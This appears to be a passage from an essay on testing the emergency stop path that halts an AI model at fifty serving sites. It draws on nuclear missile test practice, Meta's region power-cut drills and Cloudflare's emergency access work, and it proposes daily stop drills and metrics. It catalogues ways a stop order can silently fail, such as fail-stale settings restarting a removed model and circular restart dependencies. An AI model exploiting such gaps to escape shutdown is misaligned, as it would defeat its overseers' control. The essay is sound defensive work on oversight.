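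*SELM tests weapons systems reliability, capability* (Pairsh and Knee, 2007) describes several safeguards the Air Force put in place before a 2007 test at F.E. Warren. Teams installed special enable and launch codes, checked that commands from the test centres could not reach operational silos, disconnected the cables to the missiles' igniters and inserted safety pins. The test had to show that a missile would respond to a proper command and would not respond in the wrong conditions. An AI company also needs to test both, so each drill should include forged, expired and repeated orders that every site ought to reject.

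Some of the commands come by radio from an E-6B overhead, so the test also covers the backup path. Offutt Air Force Base's *625th STOS validates secondary launch capability* describes such a test over Montana in September 2025 and quotes an officer saying that every step up to first-stage ignition can take place. At Minot in 2006, those steps included opening the silo door (Bressendorff, 2006, *91st Space Wing set to launch ... almost*).

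The rest of the force stays ready during a test. At Minot in 2012, the wing's other 144 missiles remained on alert, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Other missiles, or bombers and submarines, cover the targets of the six being tested. The Air Force also uses the tests to check changes to software and equipment, which is one reason it plans them five years ahead. Waller's *625th Strategic Operations Squadron completes SELM test* quotes an officer who says the tests cost less than real launches and are less likely to alarm other countries.

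### What the tests may overstate

Two tests a year with six missiles each cover twelve missiles, so the Air Force would need more than thirty years to test all 400, even if it never chose the same one twice. Bressendorff reports that planners try to pick missiles they haven't tested before. A mini-squadron of two centres and six silos also can't reproduce some faults of a full squadron, such as the jammed cable of 2010.

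Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a 2020 instruction on nuclear testing from US Strategic Command under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) argues that the instruction's methods may give commanders false confidence. The instruction requires an estimate of how likely crews are to receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary in time, but Strategic Command leaves that estimate out when it calculates the weapon's reliability. In Hayes's hypothetical example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew succeeds 85 per cent of the time, so the true chance of success is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent.

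An AI company could easily make the same omission. If its stop channel works 99.9 per cent of the time but crews recognise only 80 per cent of real emergencies, the company will stop about 80 per cent of them, and improving the channel further would barely raise that figure.

Hayes also describes the grades for Giant Ball, a test of the radio link between the aircraft and the silos. Connectivity of 99 per cent earns a green, and anything below 96 per cent earns a red. Even 99 per cent would be poor for a stop order, because the order would fail at one or more of the fifty sites about two times in five.

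Hayes also revives a deeper objection from a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary. Carter argued that peacetime tests predict wartime performance poorly, because an attack would keep changing the network as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and generators ran out of fuel. A single percentage for connectivity would mean very little under those conditions. Hayes has not shown that the real system is unreliable, since the results are classified and Strategic Command may have revised its instruction since 2020. But Carter's point applies to any stop path that a company tests only when everything else is working.

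Real flight tests don't fill the gap, because the supply of missile parts is limited. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the defense secretary let the Air Force run fewer flight tests from 2020 to conserve parts. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that Minuteman may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, and that the Air Force will need to manage its parts carefully. An AI company uses up no parts when it stops a model, so it has little excuse for testing rarely.

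### Cutting the power on purpose

Large internet companies deliberately break parts of their systems to see whether the rest can cope. In the most ambitious recent example, Meta (2026) cut the power to entire production regions without preparing them first. A region is a group of data-centre buildings with shared power and network connections, typically 50 to 60 times the size of the units Meta normally plans to lose. Engineers began with regions not yet in service and "shadow" copies of real ones, then moved to the newest and smallest working regions, and finally cut off large ones that held important storage and AI work.

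Two of the problems they found would matter to a stop order. The first, which Meta calls the "boomerang", was that the shutdown signal also shut down the software sending it, so some services never received the signal and were left unmanaged. Meta now lets its control software ignore shutdown signals that result from a loss of power. An AI company may need a similar exemption for its receivers, but should never extend it to a machine that runs a model.

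The other problem appeared during restart. Some of the programs that start everything else in a region depended on one another, so none could start first. Meta now tests for these loops continually and has a separate recovery kit to break any it misses. In the fifty-site design, a key server that needed a running model to approve its requests would create the same kind of loop.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has practised restoring its engineers' access to its systems when the normal routes fail. It protects those systems with its own products, so a network failure could lock out the engineers who need to repair it. Only a few people used to have emergency access, and their tools were limited. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services. More than 200 people practised using them in a drill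 on 7 April 2026.

One of Cloudflare's other improvements would be dangerous in a stop path. A program that can't read its newest settings now uses the last set that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". A serving site that did this with its list of permitted models could restart a model that had since been removed from the list. When a site can't read the current list, it should start nothing new.

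Meta's drills also have a different goal, which is to take a region offline with users elsewhere barely noticing. A company may have an excellent record at this and never have tried a stop drill, which succeeds only if the model goes offline everywhere.

### A stop every day

The company in the example could load a tiny, harmless model at all fifty sites, and each day a different centre could order it to stop. The order would use the centre's real signing key and the ordinary channel, and would differ from a real shutdown order only in its target. This would test whether the operational codes work, which is one thing the Air Force's special codes don't test.

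Daily tests could also show whether the sites meet the required failure rate of about one in 5,000 orders. If a site's true failure rate were 1 in 5,000, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 15,000. Fifty sites tested once a day would produce 15,000 results in 300 days. If each site were tested twice a year, it would take 150 years.

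The calculation assumes that the results are independent, but a fault in the receivers' shared software could affect many of them at once. A tiny model also puts little load on the control plane, and OpenAI missed the cause of its 2024 outage because its trial cluster was too small. The company should therefore also stop and restart a heavily used model at one site each week, which would cover all fifty in about a year. Unexplained failures deserve as much attention as frequent ones. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* records a stop test that failed once in ten runs, and no one could find the cause.

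The crews also need unannounced practice with realistic evidence. Perez finds some encouragement in what followed the Boston escalator accident, in which no rider pressed the stop button. The transit authority afterwards ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator caught another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case is weak evidence, but reminders are easy to try.

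Four measures would show whether the whole arrangement works. The targets are only suggestions for this design.

| Measure | How to count it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to confirmed stop | From the first alert to the last site's confirmation, with the time of the order recorded separately | 15 minutes, including 5 to decide |
| Share of sites confirming | One, five and 15 minutes after the order, with unknown sites counted as running | 95, 99 and 100 per cent, averaged over a year's orders |
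| False stops a year | Holds and stops that a later review finds mistaken, with the user-hours lost | No more than one hold, and no full stops |
| Time to safe restart | From the third vote to normal service at the last site, with the time taken to decide recorded separately | 30 minutes after a pause, four hours after a full stop |

The valid stop in the first scenario would miss the first target badly. The technician's report came 50 minutes after the alert, although 48 sites had paused the model after seven minutes. The company should publish both figures, so that readers can see the effect of the broken network card and judge how much of the danger remained in the meantime.

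Separating decisions from machinery matters most for restarts. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a delay caused mainly by a dispute over whether Fable 5 was safe, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how quickly Anthropic's engineers can reload a model.

A low number of false stops can be misleading too, since a crew can avoid mistaken holds by never ordering any. The company should compare that number with how often crews stop a model in realistic exercises that call for it. If crews miss a third of the staged emergencies and haven't ordered a false hold in five years, they are probably too reluctant to act.
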